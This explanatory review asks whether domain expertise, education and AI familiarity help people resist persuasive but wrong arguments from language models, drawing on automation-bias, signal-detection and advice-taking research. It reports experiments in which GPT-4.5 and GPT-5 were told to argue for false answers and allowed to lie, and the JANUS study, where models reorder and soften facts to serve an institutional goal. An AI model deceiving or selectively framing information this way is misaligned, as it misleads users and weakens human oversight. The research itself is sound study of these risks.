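# Do expertise and education protect people from persuasive but wrong AI arguments?

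## What it means for expertise to protect against a wrong argument

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce a fluent argument for almost any conclusion, including a false one. Researchers in medicine, psychology, political science and computer science have studied which people these arguments mislead, and in particular whether people who know the subject or have more education are better at resisting them. They draw on earlier research into how people take advice from one another, why operators trust machines too much, and who believes fake news.

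The question matters in practice because many safeguards place a knowledgeable person between an AI system and a decision, as when a doctor signs off a diagnosis or an analyst checks a forecast. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under its text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to keep in mind that people may trust such a system too much or accept its output without thinking. This oversight works only if the overseer stops wrong output and lets correct output through. Much of the research measures only whether people stop wrong output.

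### Who counts as knowledgeable

Domain expertise is trained knowledge and experience in the field the argument is about. General education is years or level of schooling in any subject. Political knowledge is how many political facts a person knows, which researchers usually measure with a short quiz. AI familiarity is experience with AI systems, or knowledge of how they work.

A person can easily have domain expertise, general education, political knowledge or AI familiarity without having the other three. A beekeeper with forty years' experience may have left school at fifteen, ignore politics and never have used a chatbot. When an AI argues about hive disease, that beekeeper has only domain expertise. A retired scholar of medieval French who avoids newspapers and computers has general education. A bus driver with little schooling who reads the parliamentary reports every evening has political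 knowledge, and a teenager who has spent two years catching a chatbot inventing quotations has AI familiarity.

Domain expertise depends on the topic. The beekeeper is no longer an expert when the AI argues about mortgages, and the bus driver is close to one when it argues about parliamentary procedure. There is also reason to expect each kind of knowledge to protect people differently. A domain expert may already know that a claim is false. An educated person who does not know the facts may still notice that a conclusion does not follow. Someone who knows chatbots well knows that fluent text is not evidence of truth, which is a reason to doubt everything a chatbot writes but does not help identify the false parts.

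Researchers measure domain expertise crudely. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found that most researchers separated experts from non-experts by years of experience or level of training. The "non-experts" in this literature are therefore often junior doctors, who know far more medicine than the general public. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) instead ranked people by how accurately they did the task without AI. People with more experience are not necessarily more accurate, so two studies of "experts" may be about rather different people.

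### False arguments, one-sided arguments and bare recommendations

A false argument reaches a wrong conclusion through an untrue claim or a faulty step. A one-sided argument contains only true claims but misleads through omission, order and wording.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests language models for one-sidedness. Each of its 160 scenarios supplies three facts in favour of a decision, such as buying a financial product, and three against it. The model writes one summary as a neutral adviser and another as an institution with a goal, such as gaining customers. Across 12 model configurations, summaries written with the institutional goal usually included the same facts as the neutral ones, but in a different order and wording. The models tended to move favourable facts forward and soften unfavourable ones. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 can become "just $8,900".

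A reader who checks such a summary claim by claim will find nothing to correct. To resist it, the reader needs to judge how much weight each fact deserves, which is a different skill from knowing whether the fact is true. Giannouris and colleagues measured texts, not readers, so their results do not establish that anyone was misled. When Maertens, Said and colleagues surveyed the neighbouring field of misinformation in *Misleading But Not Fake* (2023), they noted that misleading content is much more common than outright falsehood, and that very little research had examined what makes people believe it. One obstacle is that researchers can mark belief in a false claim as an error, but a one-sided case may happen to support the right conclusion.

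AI advice also differs in whether it includes an argument. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, for example, saw only the AI's final classification, with no explanation of how the system had reached it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had some participants read a single line stating which answer was correct and others discuss the question with a language model for up to five minutes. The conversations were substantially more persuasive than the single line.

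An argument gives any reader more reasons to accept an answer, but it also gives a knowledgeable reader something to check. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on how much the reader already knows. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem seemed the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation. Most of the evidence on clinicians comes from simpler advice. Only 3 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used interactive language models, while the others supplied probabilities or yes-or-no decisions. How well doctors resist a wrong label is at best indirect evidence of how well they would resist a wrong argument.

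### Automation bias

People can also accept a machine's wrong output without weighing any argument, because they don't check it closely enough to notice the error. This is called automation bias. It leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. Compared with having no software, correct warnings cut errors by 58.8%, and incorrect output raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a real problem, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people working without it.

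Specialists can use their knowledge to judge a bad argument if they read it carefully, but that knowledge doesn't protect them from automation bias, as opposed to persuasion, when they accept a system's output without examining it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on older automated systems, found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis, and its size appears to vary with the task, interface and accountability.

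### Four ways to run the experiment

The most common study design in medicine is the case vignette with planted errors. Participants work through written cases or images alongside an AI's suggestions, some deliberately wrong, and researchers count how often participants follow the wrong ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a well-known example by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy less among very experienced readers than among inexperienced ones, but the very experienced readers' accuracy still fell a lot.

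Researchers can use vignettes to test directly whether people accept errors, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Vignettes are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a clinic. In the mammogram experiment, the AI was simulated, the experimenters chose its error rate, and no patient could be harmed.

In a second design, participants estimate a number, see the AI's estimate and then revise their own. Researchers usually score the revision by weight on advice, which is how far the person moves toward the AI's estimate as a share of the initial distance between the two. This score is convenient because it doesn't require a correct answer, but moving less is better only when the advice is bad, and the score doesn't measure that. Other measures of movement have the same weakness. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people with more investment expertise moved less toward an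 AI's investment advice, but that finding alone doesn't show whether they were better off.

Studies of political persuasion usually rely on attitude surveys. Participants rate how strongly they agree with a statement, talk with a language model instructed to change their view, and rate the statement again. This method measures the effect of a full argument on a topic people care about. But many political statements have no agreed right answer, so a shift in opinion measures persuasion, not error. Resistance is also hard to interpret, because a well-informed participant who doesn't change their mind may have seen through the argument or may be protecting an existing opinion. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat the second possibility as a separate factor called "myside bias", the tendency to accept whatever agrees with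 one's views. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by using factual statements that they know to be true or false.

Judged debates come closest to expert review of an argument. Two advisors argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who does not have the answer decides between them. In a variant called consultancy, a single advisor argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong. The researchers know the answer, so they can score the judge. In a debate, the judge's accuracy depends partly on how well the opposing advisor points out flaws. Consultancy has no opponent, so it is a harder test of the judge's own resistance to a wrong argument. In either format, a comparison of expert and lay judges needs questions that the experts cannot answer from memory.

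In all four designs, researchers can also ask people how much they trust the AI, but the answers are a poor guide to whether people follow its advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, most of them nurses, reported lower trust on average in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the more expert investors rated the AI higher on moral trust than the less expert did, but followed it less.

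### Selective resistance

Suppose an AI makes 100 arguments, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Reviewer A is wary of machines and rejects 30% of both kinds. Reviewer B rejects 5% of the right arguments and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Right arguments accepted (of 80) | Wrong arguments accepted (of 20) | Share of accepted arguments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 56 | 14 | 80% |
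| Reviewer B | 76 | 8 | 90% |

A rejects 24 good arguments and 6 bad ones, so one in five of the arguments A accepts is bad, the same share as before A screened them. This is indiscriminate discounting, which means giving AI advice less weight whether it is right or wrong. B rejects 12 bad arguments and only 4 good ones. This is selective resistance, which means rejecting wrong AI arguments more often than right ones.

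Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, measures a reviewer's sensitivity separately from their response threshold. The theory assumes that each argument leaves the reviewer with an impression of soundness, on a scale from weak to strong. Sensitivity is how far apart right and wrong arguments lie on that scale, and the response threshold is how strong the impression must be before the reviewer accepts an argument. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) illustrates the threshold with essay marking. Higham moved from Canada, where undergraduate essays averaged about 70%, to Britain, where about 62% was typical, and had to re-mark a first batch of essays. Higham still judged the same essays to be good or poor, but the standard for each mark had changed.

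Let H be the share of right arguments that a reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong arguments accepted. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. The quantity d′ measures sensitivity and c measures the threshold, with negative values of c for people inclined to accept. Reviewer A has H = F = 0.70, so d′ is zero and c is about −0.5. Reviewer B has H = 0.95 and F = 0.40, which gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about −0.7. By this measure B is the more lenient of the two, and yet stops twice as many wrong arguments.

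Expertise could in principle change either a reviewer's sensitivity or their threshold for accepting an argument. To raise sensitivity, it has to help the reviewer notice signs of error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several things that can hide such signs from a human overseer, including badly designed interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention. If expertise only makes people harder to convince, it raises the threshold. This can still be useful, for example when one accepted error would be a disaster. Even a reviewer with no sensitivity might then do well to reject nearly everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. But a higher threshold doesn't help a reviewer tell correct arguments from wrong ones, and it makes them reject more correct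 arguments as the AI becomes more often right.

Real people often resemble A more than B. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, from dermatologists judging skin lesions to members of the public judging headlines. When the AI wrongly disagreed with a person's first judgement, the person kept the original answer 80% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, so most of the apparent protection against wrong advice was reluctance to change one's mind. People who were good at the task unaided did not differ systematically from poor performers on these measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same two rates, which it calls relative self-reliance (how often people who start out right reject wrong advice) and relative AI reliance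 (how often people who start out wrong accept right advice).

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants without AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Participants with AI experience switched less often. When the explanations were bar charts, they switched 53.0% of the time when the AI was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. On these figures, experience made people less willing to switch but no better at telling good suggestions from bad.

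### What a study of protection has to include

If A and B see only the 20 wrong arguments, A rejects 6 and B rejects 12, so B seems to have more of the same ability. But if A became warier and rejected 60% of all arguments, A would also reject 12 of the wrong ones, while the arguments A accepted would still be only 80% right. The data could not show this difference between A and B, because they differ only in how they treat right arguments. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, make the same point about fake news, where a person may believe few false headlines simply because they believe few headlines. They add that the problem arises whenever researchers compare groups, which includes comparisons of experts with lay people.

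Guay and colleagues recommend showing people both true and false items and subtracting the average rating of the false ones from the average rating of the true ones. Higham and colleagues also recommend showing both, but they object to the subtraction. In their model, people who could tell true from false equally well got a difference of about 1.0 when they used the whole of a seven-point scale and about 2.2 when they mostly used its two ends. If experts use the ends of the scale more than lay people do, they could therefore appear better at telling true from false when they are not. Higham and colleagues prefer the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well people separate true from false items across every possible threshold for accepting them. Their argument is the stronger one when people give ratings. When people simply accept or reject each item,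 H and F are enough to calculate d′.

A study must also include a lay group to show that expertise helps. Jackson and colleagues included only studies of health professionals in their review, so it compares senior clinicians with junior ones. These comparisons can show that more experience goes with more resistance, but not whether junior doctors resist better than patients or whether the profession as a whole resists worse than patients do.

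*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) has both limits. In its first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in either group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards judged it more effective in the first group. Since every physician saw only misleading labels, the experiment cannot show whether they would have relied more on accurate ones. Vinas and colleagues compared the results with their own earlier study of anonymous internet users and concluded that physicians had the same tendency as other people. But the earlier study had not attributed the labels to an AI. The studies therefore differed in both the participants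 and the stated source of the labels, and a real advantage for physicians could have been hidden if the AI attribution made the labels more persuasive.

Final accuracy can mislead even when a study includes right arguments, wrong arguments and a lay comparison group. Suppose specialists answer 90% of questions correctly on their own and lay people answer 50% correctly, and a wrong argument then overturns one in five of the correct answers in each group. The specialists finish at 72% and the lay people at 40%, though the specialists resisted no better. To separate resistance from prior knowledge, researchers can record a first answer before showing the AI's and count how often a wrong suggestion overturns a correct one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this measure of automation bias for pathology.

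Researchers can't assign expertise at random. Specialists also differ from lay people in age, confidence and how used they are to being right, and any of these might explain a difference in resistance. Confidence is a strong possibility. Jackson and colleagues found studies in which less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it contradicted their own, and Jones and colleagues found that true arguments outperformed false ones only among participants who were already very confident in their position. Unless researchers measure confidence as well as expertise, they may credit training for resistance that comes from a specialist's unwillingness to change their mind.

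## Knowing the answer and knowing the field

A person sitting in a canoe in a swimming pool drops a rock from the canoe into the water. The pool's water level falls, because the rock displaced its weight in water while it was in the canoe but displaces only its own volume once it sinks. A physics teacher who sets this puzzle every year knows the answer. An engineer who has never seen it knows the field and could probably work it out. If an AI argues that the level rises, the teacher can reject the conclusion without reading the argument, but the engineer has to find the flaw.

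Most studies would count both someone who knows the answer to a question and someone who only knows the field as experts. The difference matters because people mostly consult AI systems about things they don't already know. If experts resist wrong arguments only when they already know the answer, their expertise will help least on the questions they need the AI for.

### Four experiments on right and wrong advisors

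Jones and colleagues measured both kinds of knowledge. They wrote 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, including the canoe puzzle, choosing ones that people tend to get wrong. In a pilot, 90 students answered 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Participants in the main experiments answered all 30 and rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of them with an advisor and answered those five again. The advisor was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct, but did not mention that they had chosen its answers.

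The advisor established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often the participant switched to the advisor's answer.

Experiments 1 and 2 had 123 and 128 students. The fifth question was one the participant was very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21% to 23%. After each decision, participants in Experiment 1 received feedback telling them the correct answer, and those in Experiment 2 did not. Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random to 420 students and gave them a much easier test of resistance. Its fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with most confidence, 95% on average, so the advisor always argued for a falsehood. In Experiment 4, 263 adults recruited online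 received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant on questions they had answered confidently but not always correctly. All of them received feedback.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Switched, after an advisor that was always right | Switched, after one that was right half the time | Switched, after one that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
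| 3, AI | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

Participants who received feedback learned to rely less on an AI that had misled them, but those who received none showed no measurable learning. Among people without feedback in Experiment 3, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% to give up a correct answer, compared with 38% for an AI that had been right four times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

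Chance could explain part of the 89% in Experiment 2. Jones and colleagues estimated that people so unsure of their answers would switch about 40% of the time by chance. In Experiment 3 the chance figure was under 3%, so the 48% is better evidence that the AI changed people's minds.

The human advisors were less persuasive. Across all conversations in Experiment 4, including those where the advisor agreed with the participant from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. A good track record also helped the AI far more than it helped the humans. One possible reason is that the humans often couldn't explain even a correct answer. When they argued for the right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", compared with about 5% of the AI's.

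Participants did notice some errors without feedback. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, which were also about questions they felt sure of, the AI advisor persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued against a wrong answer and 48% when it argued against a right one. But those who had just resisted false arguments didn't become warier of the advisor in the fifth conversation. In Experiment 2, participants followed the always-right and always-wrong advisors about equally in the fifth conversation, but in a survey afterwards they rated the always-right one as wrong less often.

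This seems a bad sign for expert oversight, since a specialist who catches an AI in an error about a familiar topic ought to trust it less on unfamiliar ones. But a specialist would normally also have evidence that the design removed, which is how often an advisor disagrees with answers the specialist is sure of. Participants had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly, with high confidence in all four. An always-right advisor disagreed with the two wrong answers and an always-wrong advisor with the two right ones, so participants could tell the advisors apart only by the quality of their arguments. If an expert is right on 90% of the questions they feel sure about, an always-wrong advisor would contradict 90% of those answers and an always-right one only 10%. The failure to learn without feedback may therefore be worse among people whose confidence is a poor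 guide to the truth, as it was for these participants, who were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments.

### How far confidence in a correct answer protects

To find out who resisted, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI disagreed with a participant and its track record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. Their fitted model predicts the following rates of switching:

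| Participant's first answer | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, so the AI argues for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |
| Incorrect, so the AI argues for the truth | 83% | 77% |

At 50% confidence, people gave in to true and false arguments almost equally (sensitivity, or d′, was about 0.04). At 90% confidence, d′ was about 0.5, which is still low but shows some selective resistance. Stubbornness alone would have made confident people resist true arguments as much as false ones, but they resisted true arguments only slightly more than unsure people did. So the confident people who were right probably had something besides confidence, such as a reason for their answer that the AI's argument did not remove.

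The one-line hints in Experiment 3 support this reading. On the first four questions, without feedback, people who saw a hint instead of having a conversation switched to the hinted answer 25% of the time when it was true and 32% of the time when it was false. High confidence did not help them tell true hints from false ones. People who know why an answer is right seem able to use that knowledge only when they have an argument to test it against.

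Some of the protection came from the AI's difficulty defending false answers. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size daily and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, but GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, and it conceded in 54% of conversations. This was the final question for 47 of the 420 participants in Experiment 3 but for only 2 of 127 in Experiment 2, so the lower rate of switching in Experiment 3 is partly due to questions whose correct answers were easier to defend. However, the effect of confidence in the pooled analysis became slightly stronger when the researchers excluded conversations in which the AI conceded, so it does not depend on those concessions.

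GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had by then dropped the questions on which models conceded most, but even on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it argued for a false answer. Human advisors won 65% of their final conversations when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. The experiment was too small to establish that the gap between arguing for the truth and arguing for a falsehood is narrower for the AI. If it is, people who know the right answer have less protection from a capable model than from another person.

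Participants gave 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 55% of those were correct, so the protected group, answers that were both confident and right, made up only about one in nine. A specialist answering questions in their own field should be confident and right far more often. This is probably the main way expertise protects people, and this protection depends on how many of the relevant answers the specialist already knows.

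### Why self-rated expertise did not predict resistance

Jones and colleagues also asked participants how much they had studied physics, logic and probability, on a five-step scale from "None" to "Advanced" (a college major or professional). People who reported more study of a subject were more confident and more often correct on questions in it, but they were no harder to persuade. There was no clear relationship between study and persuasion for physics or logic, and for probability there was a slight tendency for people who had studied more to be persuaded more. Based on these results, the researchers suggest that expertise may be less useful for resisting persuasion than a willingness to think carefully.

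That conclusion goes further than the data support. Only 3% of the ratings were "Advanced", and 19% were "None". Nearly all the participants in the first three experiments were psychology undergraduates of about 21, and those in the fourth were members of the public. The experiments therefore mostly compared people who had taken a little physics with people who had taken slightly more.

The ratings were also only weakly related to whether people answered correctly. If the published coefficients refer to single steps on the scale, each step raised confidence by one percentage point and the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.07. Moving from "None" to "Advanced" would then raise accuracy from, say, 47% to 54%. Professional physicists would surely do better than 54% on two-choice physics puzzles. Since the ratings barely separate people who know the answers from people who don't, we can't expect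 them to predict who will resist a false argument about those answers.

The analysis may also have hidden a protective effect of expertise. Suppose studying physics makes people confident in correct answers, and this confidence protects them. A regression that holds initial confidence constant compares experts and novices who were equally sure, so it would find no effect of expertise even though expertise had protected people. Jones and colleagues don't state which variables they held constant in this regression, but they did hold confidence constant in a neighbouring one, on personality and persuasion. Even if they didn't do so here, the way they selected questions had much the same effect. Each person's final question was the one they were least sure of or the one they were most sure of, depending on the experiment, so confidence varied little between people within an experiment.

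In this sample, however, the adjustment could not have hidden much. Four steps of expertise raised confidence by about four percentage points. In the pooled model, a four-point rise in confidence lowers the chance of being persuaded by less than three points among people who started with the right answer. The adjustment would matter far more in a study of real specialists, who might be 40 points more confident than lay people on questions in their field.

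Selective resistance may be harder to detect than protection through confidence. The published analysis tested whether people with more expertise were harder to persuade overall, and did not report results for true and false arguments separately. If expertise makes someone more likely to accept good arguments and more likely to reject bad ones, the two changes can cancel out. The analysis would then show no effect of expertise, even though such an expert would be an ideal reviewer.

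The evidence that careful thinking protects people is somewhat better, but not strong. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thought, were about four percentage points less likely to be persuaded. The scale had only three items, and after correction for the number of traits tested, the result for changes in confidence was significant but the result for switching answers narrowly missed. This finding also concerns resistance to arguments in general. The null result for expertise suggests only that some extra coursework in a subject does not help people much against a fluent argument on a tricky question they have probably never seen.

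### Equal resistance, unequal accuracy

Even if the null result holds for real experts too, and they yield to an AI exactly as often as lay people do, they would still usually be more accurate because they know more to begin with. The size of this advantage can be calculated with simple algebra.

Let p be the share of questions that a person answers correctly alone and q the share on which the AI argues for the correct answer. Let y be the probability that the person switches when the AI disagrees, and assume that it is the same for true and false arguments and that people keep their answer when the AI agrees. The person ends up right either by starting out right and not being talked out of it, or by starting out wrong and being corrected:

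final accuracy = p[1 − y(1 − q)] + (1 − p)yq = (1 − y)p + yq.

The resulting accuracy is a weighted average of the person's own accuracy and the AI's, where the AI's weight is the person's readiness to switch. The table compares an expert who would get 80% right alone with a lay person who would get 50%, at two of the switching rates that Jones and colleagues observed without feedback.

| | AI always wrong | AI right half the time | AI always right |
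|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, switches 48% of the time | 42% | 66% | 90% |
| Lay person, switches 48% of the time | 26% | 50% | 74% |
| Expert, switches 89% of the time | 9% | 53% | 98% |
| Lay person, switches 89% of the time | 6% | 50% | 95% |

The expert's lead after the AI's involvement is always (1 − y) times its original size. At a 48% switching rate, about half of the 30-point lead remains. At 89%, only three points remain, and an expert facing an AI that is always wrong ends up with 9% accuracy, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. A persuasive AI can therefore cancel most of the benefit of expertise even if experts and lay people respond to it in the same way.

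An expert's lead over lay people also depends on being more likely to start with the right answer. On a question that is new to the whole field, an expert may have no such advantage, and only an ability to judge the argument itself would help.

Jones and colleagues deliberately excluded this head start from their design. An unusually knowledgeable participant who got 24 of the 30 questions right would still have discussed two right and two wrong answers in the first four conversations, like everyone else. This is a sensible way to isolate resistance, but it means the experiments can't show how much better off an expert would be after a day of ordinary questions, since the expert would have started out right on most of them.

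### Familiarity with the particular question

If knowing the answer matters more than knowing the field, researchers should ask people about each question separately. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* did so with 125 high-school graduates. Each saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to solve it given time, or could not solve it. They then judged whether the AI was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

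One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw either the AI's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a case for the answer, or a case for and against it. The study measured "false trust", the share of a person's accepted answers that were wrong. Someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%.

| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary | Case for | Case for and against |
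|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 29% | 33% | 21% | 33% | 29% |
| "I might be able to solve it" | 51% | 41% | 45% | 37% | 36% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 54% | 44% | 48% | 54% | 46% |

False trust was highest among people who could not solve the problem, regardless of what was shown with the AI's answer. Unsure participants did worst on only one measure, accuracy when shown a summary of the AI's reasoning. They judged 52% of those answers correctly, compared with 57% for people who could not solve the problem. Since the participants had similar schooling, the table suggests that knowing how to solve a particular problem can make a large difference among people with about the same general knowledge of the field.

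Some of that difference may come from which problems people knew. The AI was wrong on half of the problems overall, but not necessarily on half of those that people said they knew. If it was right more often on the easy ones, people who knew the answer would have had fewer wrong answers to accept. They also had to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, unlike the others, so they may have resisted partly because they had already committed to an answer. Each group had only 200 judgements, split three ways by familiarity, so the differences between kinds of explanation are too uncertain to rely on. The ordering by familiarity is more convincing because it appears in all five columns.

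Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no such ordering. They asked 208 people to check eight factual claims with the help of an AI, which labelled each claim true or false and was wrong half the time. Participants could open two documents that the AI had used, then either adopted its verdict or chose to do more research. Afterwards they rated how well they had known each claim beforehand. Across the three versions of the task, people adopted the AI's verdict on 53% of the claims they knew something about and 56% of the claims that were new to them, a difference too small to mean much.

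This doesn't show that familiarity fails to protect people. "Some knowledge" of a claim meant having come across it without being sure whether it was true. Only 2.5% of the ratings, about 40, were "full knowledge", meaning that the person felt sure of the answer. People were also instructed to treat every claim as new, even if they had seen it before, which meant not using what they already knew about it. Warren and colleagues compared familiarity only with overall agreement, which can hide selective resistance.

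The experiment's result across all claims, familiar or not, is more informative. People adopted 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. This is about twice the sensitivity of the confident participants in the pooled analysis of the puzzle conversations, even though the claims were mostly new to people in the experiment. They had the documents, however, and 64% opened both for every claim. The AI also displayed how certain it was, and choosing to do more research is easier than declaring the AI wrong, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, people with little prior knowledge can apparently reject a good share of wrong answers when they have the evidence and it is short enough to read.

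### Near and exact expertise

None of these participants were specialists. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, came closer to the contrast between the physics teacher and the engineer. They hired five experts, four with PhDs, to assess AI-written reports on research questions, mostly in computer science. In one setting, four of the experts chose existing questions in or near their own area. In the other, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. Mostly the same people worked in both settings, so their general competence hardly varied, but the questions in the second setting were closer to what they knew best.

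The experts marked the paragraphs they thought irrelevant to the question, and a language model did the same. Hwang and colleagues then took the ten reports with the most disagreement from each setting and showed the experts the 151 passages where their judgements differed from the model's, along with the model's reasoning where it was available. For each passage, an expert could keep the original judgement, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective.

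Experts switched to the model's judgement less often on their own questions than on questions that were merely near their expertise. But they kept their own judgement at about the same rate in both settings, between 15% and 17% of the time. On their own questions, they were more inclined to call the difference subjective.

The evidence is thin. The statistical test treated the 151 disagreements as independent, though they came from only five people, and one or two unusually agreeable experts could account for much of the difference. The questions also differed between the settings. The experts had initially agreed with the model about relevance more often on their own questions, so the remaining disagreements may have been closer calls, which would be a good reason to call them subjective. Nobody had established which paragraphs were irrelevant, either. The experts who switched on less familiar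 questions may have been giving in to a plausible explanation, or the explanation may have helped them notice something they had missed.

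## Experts who discount AI advice whether it is right or wrong

Experts who give little weight to anyone else's opinion will resist wrong AI arguments, but they will also miss the benefit of right ones. They lose more when the advice deserved more weight.

### How much weight advice deserves

Written as a formula,

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

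Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 20%, an AI puts it at 60%, and the analyst settles on 30%. The analyst has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it.

Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how wrong the analyst and the AI tend to be. Let P be the variance of the person's errors and A the variance of the adviser's. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, a final estimate that gives the advice weight w has error variance

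(1 − w)²P + w²A.

This is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − w)P + 2wA, equals zero, so the best weight is

w* = P ÷ (P + A).

The table applies this to advice with a standard error of 10.

| | Own standard error | Best weight | Error variance at weight 0 | At weight 0.2 | At the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 68 | 50 |
| Lay person | 20 | 0.8 | 400 | 260 | 80 |

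The expert should give the advice less weight than the lay person does, so finding lower weight among experts is not enough to show bias. But an expert who gives the advice a weight of only 0.2 has an error variance of 68 when 50 was attainable. An expert who gives it a weight below about 0.11 is less accurate than a lay person who uses the advice well.

The formula changes if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they learned from the same textbooks or are looking at the same image. With a correlation of r between their errors, the best weight is

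w* = (P − r√(PA)) ÷ (P + A − 2r√(PA)).

An expert whose estimates have a standard error of 5 should give a weight of 0.2 to independent advice with a standard error of 10. If the correlation between the expert's errors and the advice's errors is 0.5, the best weight is zero. Some experts who ignore an AI may therefore be right to do so, but researchers can't tell without knowing how strongly the two sets of errors are correlated.

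Most people, expert or not, give advice too little weight. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers of differing quality. They then compared people's revised judgements with the best possible revision for each trial. People followed the better advisers more, but not enough, and fell furthest short of the best possible revisions when the adviser was best. This happened even when people were told their own accuracy and the adviser's. Some of what looks like professional pride in experts may therefore be a tendency most people share.

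### Forecasters who discounted people and algorithms alike

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgement, even when the algorithm is better. In the best-known experiments on it, published in 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference, which they called algorithm appreciation, among people who had not seen any mistakes. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people.

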